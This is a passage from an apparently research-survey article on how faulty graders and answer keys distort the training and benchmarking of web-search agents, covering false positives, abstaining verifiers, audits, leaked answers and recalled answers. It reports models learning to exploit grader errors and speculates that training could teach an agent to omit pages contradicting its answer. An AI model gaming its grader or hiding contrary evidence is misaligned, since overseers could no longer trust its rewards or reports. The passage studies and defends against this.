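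When each of the 64 questions had its own wrong answer that earned a reward, training mostly removed the mistakes. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 questions shared one such answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong ended at 16% and true accuracy at 84%. What the model learns on one question affects the others, so it soon stops giving an answer that is rewarded on one question and fails on the other 63, but no question discourages an answer that is rewarded on all of them.

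The results for the shared answer ranged from 2% to 56% across repetitions and depended on the size of the training steps. The model is also far too small to show what a research agent would do. But the idea fits the other experiments and suggests that grading errors are more worrying when an agent can exploit them on many questions. A grader that gives credit for any reply listing several candidates lets an agent earn undeserved rewards on every question, while one that wrongly accepts "Nordsund Bridge" as another name for Halsvik Bridge spoils only one.

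### From mathematics and code to search

Research agents such as DAGent have trained on the verdicts of model graders, but Gupta and Joshi found no training studies that examined the errors of verifiers that do their own investigating. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

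The results should apply best to graders that compare an agent's answer with a short reference answer. Comparing two bridge names is much like comparing two numbers, and an agent has little room to mislead a grader that sees only the extracted answer. If the grader reads a whole report, the agent has far more text with which to influence the verdict.

A verifier without a reference answer is riskier as a source of rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the same holds for search, a verifier could become less reliable as the agent it trains improves. An agent also chooses which pages to cite, so training might teach it to leave out pages that contradict its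 answer. No experiment in the review tests this.

A deep-research run, however, can take hundreds of steps, so a laboratory can do fewer runs than it could with arithmetic, and the agent has fewer chances to happen to produce something the grader wrongly accepts. But laboratories usually begin with a strong model, which may find a weakness in the grader sooner.

### Rule checks and classifiers

Huang and colleagues had a program compare answers first and called a small, general-purpose model only when the program found no match. Average accuracy after training was 57.3%, up from 55.0% with the program alone, and training took 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system, TinyV, which gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added only 6% to the time per step, but its developers did not report its false positive rate.

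These gains came from recovering correct answers that the program had rejected. A team training a search agent could also reduce false positives by adding rules that reject an empty or unreadable answer before it reaches the model. Such rules take almost no compute, but each one catches only a failure that someone anticipated.

A classifier-type verifier outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which leaves less intermediate text for a misleading reply to influence. When Huang and colleagues trained with one called xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement and there was no late collapse. However, a classifier needs labelled examples to train on, and it gives no explanation for people to check. Better accuracy on a fixed test set may also improve the trained model only slightly. In another study in the review, xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based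 checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Teams can also retrain a judge on the replies that fooled it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search for weaknesses still found replies that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

### Verifiers that may abstain

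A verifier that must answer yes or no has to guess when there isn't enough evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets its verifier abstain. The verifier checks whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone, such as saving a note. It first looks around the device and lists what must be true if the task is done, then inspects the screen, files or databases. It reports success only if it finds evidence for every item on the list, and the agent's own claim to have finished doesn't count. It reports failure only if it finds two separate pieces of evidence against an item, and otherwise it abstains.

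The table compares it with a judge that is given only the final screen and decides in one call. Abstentions count as rejections in the false positive rates.

| Benchmark | False positive rate, one-call judge | False positive rate, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

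A verifier can lower its false positive rate simply by accepting fewer runs, but VeriCUA lowered its rate without rejecting many more successful runs than the one-call judge. On ScienceBoard, it accepted 60% of the successful runs, the same share as the one-call judge. It accepted more on AndroidWorld and slightly fewer on OSWorld. Some of the OSWorld errors counted against VeriCUA may have been correct judgments, because the researchers concluded that the official test had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs in question.

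The share of accepted runs that are failures also depends on how often the agents succeed. VeriCUA's false positive rate was much lower on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, yet 23% of the runs it accepted on ScienceBoard had failed, compared with 20% on OSWorld. The agents had succeeded on only 24% of the ScienceBoard tasks, compared with 44% on OSWorld.

In one test, a check used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds, while a simpler verifier that wrote a single test program used 16,000 tokens and took 60 seconds. Sun, Yu and colleagues say the method makes roughly ten times as many calls as a one-call judge, and they recommend it for filtering data and assigning rewards rather than for interactive use. Abstentions also cause problems in training. A laboratory that drops the undecided runs probably loses more of the hard questions than of the easy ones, while treating those runs as failures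 punishes some correct answers.

Abstaining would make sense when a search agent's verifier confirms three of the four conditions for Harald Lunde but can't access the library catalogue that might confirm the fourth. A team could then pay a person to check that answer instead of letting the verifier guess.

### Audits before and during training

Zhang found that a check that takes little compute can show, before training, where false positives will occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to produce more undeserved rewards later, during training (a correlation of 0.80). A team training a search agent could do the same with a few runs per question and a more rigorous grader.

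An audit before training can't reveal habits that the model hasn't learned yet. Huang and colleagues noticed their verifier's failure because they regraded replies to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own replies at the start and end of training, and testing model graders with replies designed to fool them. Training a search agent already produces the runs, so regrading a sample of the answers would add little to the cost.

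Repairing a problem takes more than detecting it. In the arithmetic experiments, training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when a correct checker replaced the flawed one on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed checker had wrongly rewarded. Using a person as the correct checker that often is far too expensive.

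When a team can fix only some of a grader's errors, the choice of which to fix matters. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to their multiplication checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. Removing the errors that the model repeated across questions helped most. An audit of a search agent's accepted answers should therefore group the wrong ones by kind of mistake and start with the kind that affects the most questions.

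## Wrong answer keys and correct answers that were not researched

A grader that follows its prompt perfectly can still give a misleading verdict if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the key for the bridge question gives a main span of 412 metres, copied from an old guidebook, but the true span is 421 metres. The grader would reject an agent that found the engineer's drawings and accept one that found the guidebook. Even when the key is correct, a match doesn't show that the agent did any research. An agent that remembers the answer from training, guesses it or finds it on a leaked list gets the same "yes" as one that worked it out from sources.

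### Ten errors in 200 questions

Zhao and colleagues audited 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions with FineVerify, which checks a candidate answer against each condition in the question. They flagged questions where the agent gave the reference answer but FineVerify couldn't confirm every condition, and questions where several answers met all the conditions. Two of the researchers independently checked each flagged question and counted an error only if both agreed. They confirmed ten errors, or 5% of the sample.

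| Problem | Questions | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A condition in the question is false | 4 | The question says the bridge opened in the 1930s, but it opened in 1941 |
| Several different answers fit | 3 | Two engineers meet all four conditions |
| The answer has several names | 3 | The key lists "Halsvik Bridge" but not "Crown Bridge" |

Zhao and colleagues didn't have to replace any of the ten reference answers. They corrected the question in four cases and added other accepted answers in six. A false condition in a question therefore doesn't make a grader reject the expected answer, but it can lower the scores of careful agents. An agent that finds Harald Lunde and learns that his bridge opened in 1941 will rule him out if it trusts the question, while a less careful agent will submit his name and get credit.

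The true share of flawed questions is probably higher than 5%, because the researchers reviewed only the questions that FineVerify flagged. Sampling error adds uncertainty too, since ten errors in 200 questions are compatible with a rate of about 3% to 9%.

### Bad keys and a score near 90%

If a share $k$ of the answer keys is wrong and an agent scores $S$, its true accuracy could be anywhere from $S-k$ to $S+k$. It is $S+k$ if the agent correctly answered every question with a wrong key and the grader rejected all those answers. It is $S-k$ if the agent gave the same wrong answer as the key each time. With 5% wrong keys, a score of 90% can mean a true accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%.

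The errors in BrowseComp-Plus leave a narrower range for the true accuracy. All ten reference answers remained acceptable, so answers that matched them were still correct and the errors could only lower a score. A score of 90% would then mean a true accuracy between 90% and 95%. If graders also recognised the alternative names and agents overlooked the false conditions, only the three questions with different valid answers could lower the score, and the upper limit would fall to 91.5%.

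Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, they can account for at most a tenth of the rejected answers when an agent scores 50%, but up to half when it scores 90%. A team that studies its best agent's failures could spend much of its time on mistakes in the key.

Bad keys can affect comparisons even though every agent faces the same key, because luck can decide which of two valid answers an agent finds. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp by about nine questions. If 5% of BrowseComp's 1,266 keys (about 63) were bad, and each agent had an independent 50% chance of matching each bad key, a gap of nine or more questions would arise by luck about one time in eight. If only 1.5% of the questions worked this way, the typical gap from luck would be about three questions. Bad keys alone probably don't explain Astra's lead, but they could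 easily explain a lead of two or three questions.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The audit showed that correcting the benchmark's questions and reference queries can change the ranking of methods.

### Correct answers missing from the key

Gaps in an answer key can be much more common on ordinary factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the reference answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers originally labeled incorrect in the dataset were correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

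Using more graders doesn't fix this. Let $Y$ be the true label of an answer, $b$ an error that all graders share, and $\varepsilon_r$ the random error of grader $r$. The average score from $R$ graders is

$$\bar s = Y + b + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r.$$

The random part shrinks as $R$ grows, but $b$ stays the same. If the key omits "Crown Bridge" and no grader knows the old name, all nine graders can reject that answer.

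*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about teaching children to read English and Kiswahili. Three judge models from different companies voted on each short answer. The judges were told to accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, but not synonyms. During development, the researchers noticed that many of the tested models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers.

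The judges' votes couldn't have revealed the gap in the answer key, because the prompt required them to reject the synonym. All three judges agreed on 92.1% of the English short answers and 97.0% of the Kiswahili ones, which shows only that they applied the rule consistently. The useful clue was that the models taking the test agreed with each other. A native Kiswahili speaker later edited ten of 138 questions, mostly to add correct answers missing from the key.

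### Giving the grader some facts

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes a grader called FactForm, which uses evidence from Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the key. A model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and summarises the results in a short note. It doesn't yet see the agent's answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which facts it collects.

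The grader then fills in a form, and a program turns the entries into a score. An answer that matches the reference gets 1. An answer that differs from the reference gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the grader judges the answer from its own knowledge, and the answer gets 0.75 if the grader considers it correct, 0.5 if uncertain and 0 if incorrect. A false statement about what was asked cuts the score to a quarter of its value. The grader's overall estimate that the answer is right counts for 10% of the final score.

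A note that Halsvik Bridge opened as Crown Bridge would raise the score for the answer "Crown Bridge" from 0 to about 1. Without that fact, an uncertain grader would give it about 0.5.

The researchers compared FactForm with eight older methods on new answers. The best of the eight was a model that gave a yes-or-no verdict from the references alone.

| | References only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
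| Average score given to wrong answers | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Average shortfall from 1 on correct answers | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Average of the two errors | 0.112 | 0.077 |

FactForm accepted many correct answers that would otherwise have been rejected, but it also accepted more wrong ones. If these figures are treated as error rates, FactForm makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 28% of the answers are correct. It cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as a reference-only grader. The reference-only grader was more accurate on answers that the original labels marked correct, so the extra facts may not be worth their cost when the answer key is complete.

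The notes also lowered the average error of ordinary graders by 0.017 to 0.019, about half of FactForm's advantage over the best of them. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grading model instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the other graders.

This method would be difficult to apply to research agents. Three searches based on the question alone would rarely identify Lunde, because finding him is the whole task. The note would usually be empty, and the grader would have to rely on its memory. The grader could search for the agent's answer instead, as FineVerify does, but that answer would then influence which evidence the grader finds.

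Gaps in a key can also make a system too cautious. In a pilot with 141 answers, the researchers used exact matching against a key to choose how to adjust a model's stated confidence. Many correct answers were marked wrong, so the chosen adjustments lowered confidence too far. When the system accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, it accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only eight more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the test on new questions, the loss was smaller and could have been due to chance.

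### Answers recalled from training

An answer that matches a correct key can still come from the model's memory instead of research. *LiveBrowseComp* compares BrowseComp, whose questions date from 2025, with 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The new set also excludes widely reported events. Without tools, the tested models correctly answered between a fifth and 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions in four attempts, but less than 2% of the new ones.

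All 11 models, using search tools, scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, averaged over four runs.

| Agent | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

The ranking also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11, but on the new questions it scored higher than GLM 5.1, the best open model on BrowseComp. The gap was only about 12 questions, so the exact order is less certain than the general drop.

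People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time, which suggests the new questions weren't harder. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the drop, but there could be other causes, such as agents having more trouble than people with very recent pages.

The researchers also stripped the BrowseComp-Plus library of every document that supported the correct answer. On average, models answered 26.1% of questions correctly in four attempts without tools, but only 6.2% when they searched this reduced library. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that failed searches draw agents away from correct guesses. However, an agent that remembers Lunde, finds nothing about him and declines to name him is behaving sensibly, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish such refusals from wrong answers.

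The search logs support the paper's interpretation more directly. For every model studied, more than half of the searches started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had found. For example, an agent that already suspects Lunde only has to search for his name to check the guess.

How many questions an agent can answer from memory depends heavily on the model. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without tools, compared with an average of 1.5% for open models based on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Someone who needs the engineer's name may not care whether the agent remembered it, as long as the agent also checked it. But a high score that relies on memory is a poor guide to how well the agent will answer questions about last month's events.

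### Lucky guesses

Blind guessing matters mostly when a question has few possible answers, since the chance of naming an obscure engineer at random, for example, is close to zero. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of questions about document collections, random guessing would get about 3% of the answers right, all on questions with two options.

A partly informed guess is much more likely to succeed. Xue, Yang and colleagues tested this with artificial device logs in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026). A log might show a device switching to channel A and then break off, so nobody could know whether it later switched to B. To prove that the visible part was insufficient, the researchers constructed another complete log that was identical up to the break but led to a different answer.

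The models had instructions to answer "undetermined" in such cases. Qwen3-32B did so in only seven of 203 cases, and its answer matched the hidden reference in 87. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 21 cases and matched the reference in 85. A grader with only the reference would have marked over 40% of each model's answers correct, although the evidence supported none of those matching answers. A research agent that narrows the field to two engineers and picks one without further checking could likewise be marked correct without evidence for its choice.

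### Answers leaked onto the web

An agent that searches the live web may come across a benchmark's answers. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic confirmed, in its March 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, that BrowseComp answers had leaked into public data.

Pang and colleagues measured how leaked material affected the BrowseComp scores of five open-weight agents. Depending on the agent, 2.1% to 11.2% of runs involved leaked material, and blocking access to it lowered the overall score by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 had the largest drop, from 63.4% to 58.3%, because its accuracy on the 11.2% of its runs that involved leaked material fell from 91.6% to 46.5%.

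Agents-A1 still answered almost half of those questions correctly without the leaked material. Counting every affected run as wrong would have lowered its score by about ten points instead of five. Anthropic used that stricter rule for its multi-agent BrowseComp runs, so the reported scores may slightly understate what those agents could do without leaks. Repeating the runs with leaks blocked gives a fairer estimate but takes more compute.

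The correction also favoured Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B. Its score of 61.6% was below Agents-A1's before the correction and above it afterwards. Pang and colleagues don't report a leakage rate for Glasseeker-9B, although its score comes from runs with the blocks in place.

### Fresh questions and fixed libraries

New questions reduce recall and leaks only for a while, because models trained later may learn the answers and published questions can leak again. Wang and colleagues plan to renew EvoBrowseComp every year and remove questions that most of the leading models can answer without tools. Even on the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones without searching. Scores from different years will be hard to compare because the questions will differ.

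New answer keys can also have errors. When people checked 400 of EvoBrowseComp's automatically written questions, 12.2% failed at least one test. About 9% were ambiguous or didn't match their evidence. Not all of these flaws make the reference answer wrong, but the failure rate is more than twice the 5% that Zhao and colleagues found in BrowseComp-Plus. A new benchmark may therefore have less leakage but more doubtful keys than an older one that people have checked for longer.

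A fixed library such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps leaked web pages out of the search results. A model can still answer from memory, but the fixed library makes this easier to detect. Liu and Zhu study wrong answers using human labels that show which documents are sufficient to work out the answer. A program could use the same labels to flag correct answers from agents that never retrieved a sufficient document. A person would still have to check the flagged runs, because several weaker documents might together have been enough.

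### Checking the evidence and the key

A grader could also require the agent's cited pages to support each condition. This would catch an agent that guessed between two engineers and cited nothing that distinguished them. It wouldn't catch one that remembered or found a leaked answer and then looked up proper sources. This check may be enough if the aim is a reliable answer, but it doesn't measure how well the agent can find something it didn't know.

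Judging evidence is also harder than comparing two names. In a separate test, Xue and colleagues had a model judge whether answers matched the reference and whether the logs supported them. It was right 99.38% of the time, but a simple program solved every case, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would judge real web pages.

When several strong agents disagree with the answer key, it is a useful sign that the key may be wrong. Before releasing EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues had six models answer each question three times. They dropped any question on which more than 80% of the 18 answers were the same and did not match the key. This rule misses questions where the models split between two valid alternatives. It can also remove good questions on which the models make the same mistake.

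*LiveBrowseComp* relies more on human work. Several models propose a wide range of candidate answers, and reviewers check whether any candidate other than the reference meets all the conditions. A second valid answer can therefore be found even if only one model proposes it. The process also avoids treating a popular answer as correct, which matters because models often share mistakes, as the judges in Kohli's tests did.

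To find wrong answer keys in an existing benchmark, a team could start by reviewing rejected answers that several of the best agents share. But reviewing only these would tend to raise scores, so the team should also check a sample of accepted answers for matches to wrong keys.

Some answer keys will remain doubtful even after careful review. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes HLE-Verified, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam that sorts the exam's questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A search benchmark could do the same and publish scores with and without the uncertain questions. If leaving those questions out changes which of two agents scores higher, neither has a secure lead.
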